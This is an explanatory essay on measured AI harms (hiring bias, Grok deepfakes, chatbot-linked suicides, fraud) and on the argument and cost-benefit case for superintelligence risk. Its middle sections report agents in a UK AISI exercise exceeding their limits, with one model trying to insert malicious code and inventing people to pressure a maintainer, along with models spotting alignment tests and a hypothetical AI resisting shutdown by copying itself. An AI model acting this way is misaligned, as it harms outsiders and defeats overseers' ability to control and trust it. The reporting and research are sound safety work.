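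Age bias has received less attention, but the evidence on it is more worrying. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten fairly small models before and after the later stages of training. The training made the models give more weight to qualifications, but it also lowered older applicants' chances of a callback by 3.6 percentage points. The models' decisions also became more alike, and the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After training, that share was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

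Most of the increase came from agreement about who was better qualified, which is what employers want. But an applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, and that helps much less if every employer uses similar software.

Nobody knows how many people have missed out on a job because of a biased language model. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against black, female and older applicants, as Gao and colleagues report. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications over the period in question. That figure measures how many applications may have been exposed to the alleged bias rather than how many people lost a job to it, since most of the applicants would not have been hired anyway. The claims also cover a period that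 began before employers used large language models, so the case may provide little evidence about generative AI.

On present evidence, employers who replace recruiters with a current language model would probably discriminate less against applicants with distinctively Black names. They might discriminate more against older applicants and anyone whose English the model associates with a low-status group.

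### Sexual images made without consent

A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the resulting deepfakes publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It made them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

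The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, reached a higher total by including men and children and covering 11 days. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, and counted 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million overall. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, or one every 41 seconds.

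The two totals are roughly consistent, and the sample is large enough to make the 3 million figure fairly reliable if the classification was sound. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 sampled images. Chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

These figures count images, not victims. One woman may appear in hundreds of them, and some may show people who consented or who do not exist. But publishing such an image of a real person without their consent is itself a harm. The victims ranged from Kamala Harris, the former vice-president, to a schoolgirl whose selfie Grok altered to show her in a bikini, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

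From surveys in 11 countries, UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. The estimate relies on children's own reports, so it may miss those who never found out or were too ashamed to answer.

Governments reacted within days. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the images "disgusting" and "shameful", and Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, although Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations that month.

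In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, though copies can keep spreading during that time.

The cause is easier to establish here than for most of the harms in this debate. Faked nudes existed before generative AI, but making one took time and some skill. Grok let anyone with an account make one by typing a sentence, and the company could have restricted the feature from the start.

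### Chatbots and people in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it. Both accounts could be accurate. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several similar cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida.

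Many more lawsuits followed. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (*Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, Law360). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the medicine that was keeping her alive (*OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, Law360).

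In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents some of the families, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told the broadcaster KQED that ChatGPT had convinced the boy that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three conversations, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. In December, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

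State governments have also sued OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued on 14 October, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Texas followed two weeks later, accusing the company of misleading consumers and failing to protect children, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

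In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about self-harm, its updated model responded as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version.

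The 1.2 million is again a measure of exposure, showing how many people a bad answer could reach. Most of these people were probably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have felt better afterwards. If the updated model failed as often in real conversations as it did in the test, about 100,000 people a week would get a poor response. The real rate may be lower because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test.

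A suicide that follows a conversation with a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. About 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or some 14,000 a week. In late 2025, about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT each week. At the average rate, about 1,400 of these users would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. A real effect could also easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised that number by 1%, it would cause about 700 deaths a year, too few to stand out in any country's statistics.

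Few experiments have tested what harm generative AI does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The study also cannot show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

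Chatbots can also help. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. But clinicians had designed Therabot and supervised the trial. A general chatbot has no such supervision, and it may have learned from users' ratings to flatter people when it should disagree with them.

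The conversation logs are the best evidence available in individual cases, but they can't show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent overall. A log can show that a chatbot gave a suicidal person dangerous answers, and a court may reasonably conclude that those answers contributed to a death. Judging by the lawsuits, the people at risk are mainly teenagers and adults who already have a mental illness.

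### Fraud and false information

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes. Later that year the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The forecast seems to include a great deal of fraud that doesn't involve AI, because its starting figure is almost the same as the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for internet crime of every kind in 2023. Even so, people often quote the $40 billion as the cost of AI fraud.

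The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints came to around $890 million, or 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. Unlike most of the figures above, the $890 million measures actual harm. It is probably too low, since many victims don't report the crime or can't tell that AI wrote the message that fooled them. Older people likely suffer much of the loss, because Americans over 60 report the largest losses from internet crime overall.

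In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years and cited AI as one reason. In December, Meta reported that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but enough AI fakes to decide elections would have been hard to miss.

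Experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots may be more dangerous than fake pictures. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. But the volunteers had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do the same.

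## How speculative is the risk from superintelligence?

Recommendation algorithms and generative AI have already harmed people, even where nobody has counted the victims. Superintelligence does not exist, and critics often dismiss its danger as speculative. They may mean that a catastrophe has not happened yet, that nobody can give it a reliable probability, or that there is no evidence for it. The first two are true, but the third is mostly false, because experiments and real incidents now bear on most steps of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. Only the last step, that the damage would be permanent, rests on reasoning alone.

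### The argument in five steps

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most of them run roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better than people at most work.
2. People give AI systems the power to act in the world, or the systems gain it for themselves.
3. The systems pursue goals that differ from what people want.
4. People do not notice this, or they notice and cannot correct it.
5. The result is irreversible. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

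*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates this route to catastrophe from accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus.

All five steps have to happen, so the overall probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of each step, given the ones before it. Giving every step a 50% chance produces a total of 3%, while giving every step 80% produces 33%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore change the total tenfold. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps and multiplied his estimates to get about 5% by 2070. A year later he had raised the figure to more than 10%. Multiplying can also understate the danger, because the total leaves out any route to disaster that skips one of the steps.

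### Surpassing people at most work

The first step has strong evidence, much of it new. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed a month later. Mathematicians had failed to settle this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, AI agents can rebuild some complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take a person weeks.

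These results have badly weakened the sceptical argument that AI models reason unreliably. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that the models of the time were easy to fool and sometimes failed at basic logical inference. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would overcome these faults, and in mathematics it largely has.

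Mathematics and programming suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Nobody can check so quickly whether a model has run a hospital ward well or negotiated a good treaty. A system that proves famous theorems may therefore still be a long way from outperforming people at most jobs.

How fast the gap closes depends partly on whether AI can improve itself. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds a more capable successor. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which drew on an assessment by METR. A doubling falls far short of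 an explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether that is happening. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what they had. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of automated research are no longer useful because the models score too highly on them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning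 threshold for this danger.

### Gaining the power to act

The most persuasive argument from Richards and colleagues is that AI depends on people for its physical supplies. People dig the mines, sail the ships and build the power stations that provide its electricity, chips and cables. Until machines can do all of that, a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop working. Richards and colleagues compare this dependence to our need for the plants that make our oxygen, and expect AI to preserve people for the same reason. They also expect robotics to lag behind software, which can copy itself almost instantly, so fully automating the economy would take a long time and give people many chances to stop.

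The argument that AI depends on human workers would still hold if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematical ability does not replace the people who lay cables. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone soon. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control, since a system that needs workers to run power stations has a motive to keep them alive but no motive to let them decide how to use the power.

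A system does not need a body to affect the world. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into computer networks or persuade people to act for it. Today's agents can do weaker versions of some of these things, because people connect them to the internet to make them useful.

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents had misused that access during a cybersecurity exercise it had been running on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer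 who maintained it.

The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Richards and colleagues had foreseen that AI might manipulate people, and proposed training the public to resist it, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. Ordinary caution worked in July, but AISI judged that several attempts had come close to succeeding, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them if an alert person had not.

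### Pursuing the wrong goals

An AI system could acquire harmful goals without anyone intending it, because people rarely say exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. Swoboda and colleagues combine this problem with instrumental convergence, the idea popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system trying to cure a disease cannot succeed if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and more money and computing power would help it. It might therefore resist being shut down even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

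For a long time this was only an argument. The July incident was a small-scale test of part of it, because nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it used deception to complete its task.

The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking. Because of those conditions, the incident is not evidence of how often released products would attack people. The conditions explain how the model was able to attack, but not why it attacked when it did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and stayed within the exercise in the other 34.

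The model might also have thought that everyone involved was fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the situation in a simulation and adding more and more information showing that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they did so, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every run when they let it continue the task. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, but it attacked in the other three.

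They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 0% to 8% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its written reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated.

This counts as misalignment, which AISI (2026) takes to include breaking the limits people set, but it is not evidence that Mythos 5 wanted power or feared being switched off. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and no agent in the July exercise tried to break out of AISI's secure environment. According to a plausible explanation in Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, training makes models better at getting things done and also teaches them to cheat,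 and models are now capable enough for the cheating to matter. If so, the problem could grow as models become more capable, even if they develop no new motives.

Serious cases are rare so far. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that it searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, and no other cases as severe. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation and was then mistakenly connected to the internet, so they are weaker evidence of bad goals than the AISI replays.

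### Noticing and correcting the problem

People noticed the July attacks, and AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. After its agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Both responses are examples of the correction that step 4 assumes will fail.

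Both incidents also came close to being examples of the failure. The unsanctioned activity at AISI began on 25 July, but the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, so the activity went unnoticed until a general security alarm picked it up three days later. The break-in at Hugging Face surprised OpenAI.

It is even harder to know whether a correction has worked. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios. But they also more often raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

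Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous assessment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. If a model did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the current risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

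Some of the AISI results support this. When Mythos 5 did not go through with a simulated attack, it usually gave a practical obstacle as the reason, such as failing to create an account. Later Anthropic models more often gave as the reason that the attack was harmful or outside the task. If people are safe today mainly because AI systems are unable to harm them, progress on step 1 removes some of that safety.

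Sceptics reply that people will have plenty of opportunities to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a machine and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare for them, for example by copying itself to other computers. That answer comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the ability to outwit people is already part of their definition of superintelligence.

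Their answer about earlier opportunities is better. To stop before building a dangerous system, people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. Events in 2026 have weakened both sides' arguments. As the sceptics predicted, clear warnings came before superintelligence, and the heads of the main companies have since agreed that the pace should slow. But several of the warnings surprised the developers or testers of the systems involved, and the pace at Anthropic has doubled.

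Another popular objection is that the real danger is human carelessness and malice. If so, better rules and more careful people would prevent an AI catastrophe, and superintelligence would need little attention. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study how AI could take over to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most. They add that the objection becomes trivial if every failure counts as human weakness.

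The July incident supports part of the objection. AISI had set up the exercise incorrectly in some runs, so agents believed there was no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. More careful people could have used tighter internet controls to contain the attack and protect everyone outside, but the model would still have had the tendency to attack.

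### Damage that nobody can undo

No experiment has tested the final step in the argument for this risk, which is that a system much more capable than its overseers could make power grids, banks and communications depend on it, so that switching it off would do terrible damage, and that people might get only one chance to make it safe. Direct evidence that this was true would come too late to use.

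Richards and colleagues argue that history does not support the idea that more intelligent species routinely wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were more intelligent than plants. The example shows that intelligence is not necessary for causing an extinction and does not guarantee surviving one. But it is less comforting than they suggest, because the plants destroyed other species as a side effect of growing, not by competing with them or hunting them. People who worry about misalignment expect something much closer to this kind of side effect.

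Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject this one. An uncontrolled AI system might do enormous damage before people defeated it, or different AI systems might restrain each other. There is no more direct evidence for either possibility than for permanent defeat. Some researchers think people could instead lose control gradually, through many smaller harms.

### What researchers' estimates mean

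Since nobody can observe the outcome, people often cite surveys of experts. In the largest, the research group AI Impacts collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it had contacted. In one question, it asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much larger figures.

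The survey included four versions of a question about outcomes of this kind, and each person who completed it answered two, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In one version, quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median probability given to these outcomes was 5% in three versions and 10% in the fourth.

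The 10% came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have changed the answers. The researchers' other forecasts were unstable too. Their median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

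A newer survey, from February 2026, polled attendees at a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The surveys asked different questions, since AI Impacts' question about AI in general set no deadline and the summit's figure covers existential risk as a whole. People also tend to enter this field because they already think the danger is large. The two surveys therefore cannot show that AI researchers in general have become more worried since 2023.

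The median of 5% is the middle of a range of personal judgements. It cannot be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. The respondents know how to build AI, but that does not necessarily make them good at predicting what governments, companies and armies will do with it, and they have had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also discussed concern about the survey's association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the threat from AI. That association is a good reason to read the questions carefully, but AI Impacts' respondents came from the whole field.

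The figure is still informative, even if it is unclear how to act on a probability this uncertain. About half of a large sample of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the concern is not limited to a small fringe or to executives with products to sell. Most of the researchers surveyed did not consider catastrophe the most likely outcome. Governments rely on similar judgements about nuclear war between great powers, which has also never happened.

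### Whether the industry invented the story

Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), thinks arguing over such numbers misses the point. He objects that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and when Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on the BBC, the presenter could only express shock. Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, and that companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too powerful for anyone else to understand.

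Good made the argument in a 1965 paper, before the companies existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, and some now exists. AISI, a government body, published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. METR's independence is limited, though, because it has to ask Anthropic for access and Anthropic can remove most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

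Ball's complaint about expertise is strongest on the questions with the least evidence. Engineers can measure whether a model proves theorems or attacks someone else's software. But whether a society could recover control of its power grid, banks and army depends on institutions as much as machines, and building language models gives nobody special authority to answer that question.

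## How can a present harm be weighed against a possible catastrophe?

Even someone who trusts an estimate of the danger from superintelligence has to decide how much to spend on reducing it and what to give up. Economists and philosophers often start with expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An invented example shows how the method works and why people distrust it.

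### Two invented programmes

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A repairs faulty hospital software and is certain to save 2,000 lives. Programme B pays for research that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so B saves 8.2 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,200 lives in expectation, about four times as many as A.

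The 8,200 lives saved by B are an average over a million cases. In 999,999 of them, B makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining one it saves everyone.

The two programmes are equally good if B cuts the chance of extinction by 2,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 2.4 in ten million. If B's supporters have overstated its effect by more than about four times, A is the better choice. Nobody can estimate a research programme's effect on extinction that precisely. AI researchers' estimates of the whole risk varied with the wording of the survey question, and the whole risk should be easier to judge than a tiny change in it.

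### Counting people who do not exist yet

The comparison so far counts only B's benefit to people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that all the consequences of an action matter equally, whenever they happen. Because the number of future people could be astronomical, they conclude that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the distant future.

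If 10 billion people live on Earth in each century for the next million years, 100 trillion people are still to come. B then saves 100 million lives in expectation, and it would still save more than A if its true effect were almost 50,000 times smaller than its supporters believed. Even if A saved a million people for certain, the 100 million expected from B would be higher.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that it is good to add happy lives to the future, but thinks calculations like this one are badly wrong. Surviving one century does not guarantee surviving the next 9,999. Many longtermists put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 15% to 20%. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two and 51% of surviving three. Added over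 all future centuries, these chances give an average of only four more centuries. The expected number of future people is then 40 billion instead of 100 trillion, and B's expected benefit to them falls from 100 million lives to 40,000.

If the future is more dangerous, removing any one danger is less valuable, because something else would probably kill everyone soon anyway. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. A superintelligence under human control might help cause this, but nobody has evidence that it could keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries.

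Thorstad also criticises Nick Bostrom's calculation that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The calculation holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today cannot make their distant descendants keep the risk that low.

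Falling birth rates also reduce the expected number of lives saved. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the long-run average is about 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion future people, B saves about 38,000 lives in expectation, including those of people alive today.

These corrections are a serious problem for anyone who ranks B first because of the distant future. But they barely change the original estimate of 8,200 lives, which was already enough to rank B above A.

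The comparison also depends on what else the money could do. Thorstad applied his corrections to an earlier estimate of what it would cost to save a year of life through a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. Under one of the three methods for estimating how often such catastrophes happen, the figure rose from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000, assuming a 20% risk per century and no effect on later centuries. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so a donor should clearly prefer them. A government might still find the programme reasonable, because American analysts often treat $50,000 as an acceptable price for a year of healthy life when they assess medical treatments.

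### Catastrophe first, for the sake of people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations entirely. Thornley also helped write the longtermist argument above, but he and Shulman think a democracy cannot base its policy on that argument because it "overshoots". It could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that.

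They instead use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

Shulman and Thornley list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world's population will stay below 9 billion over that period, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of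 Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

That is well above the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

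The weak point is their estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, though a modest one if they are right that the total risk over the decade is almost 2%. On their most cautious figures, the measures are not worthwhile if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

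Their calculation is also mostly about dangers other than AI. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the costs they itemise, and most of the rest would go on preventing pandemics. To justify $10 billion under the same cautious assumptions, the AI work alone would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. That is a small reduction if an AI disaster is at all likely, but no measurement confirms that research would achieve it.

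Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

In his main model, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in about ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If Jones counts future people equal in number to those alive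 today, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

Because his assumptions were uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in one third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. This is the case with a risk of 0.1%, for example, if his other main assumptions are unchanged.

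The one-in-three figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has data on how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, so it is not the chance that the money would be wasted. His work does show that someone who cares only about people alive today and believes the risk is as low as 1% can still have good reason to spend heavily, provided the spending works.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a similar figure without that condition. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, and conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure is what society would pay to remove the danger completely, which no available measure would do. It is therefore an upper limit on a sensible budget and is little help in judging whether the next research grant is worth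 its cost.

The same kind of economics can also justify enormous risks. In a presentation later that year, Jones (2025) asked how large a chance of killing everyone would be acceptable in return for very fast economic growth. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the answer is 33%. If each doubling adds less than the one before, it falls to 2% or below. But if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk even in this second case would be about 25%, because deaths from cancer and deaths from AI count equally in the model. Many people would find that monstrous, and it is a good reason not to base the decision on such a formula alone.

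In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024) makes an argument that does not assign a monetary value to life. He develops the principle he had put forward with Connelly, that even an unlikely danger deserves attention if it would do enough damage. Emergency departments examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary examination. By the same reasoning, people who want to dismiss the risk of extinction need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

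Price compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. For AI that could wipe out the species, he suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of roughly 1 in 10 million, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. The 1% risk in Jones's model is 100,000 times higher.

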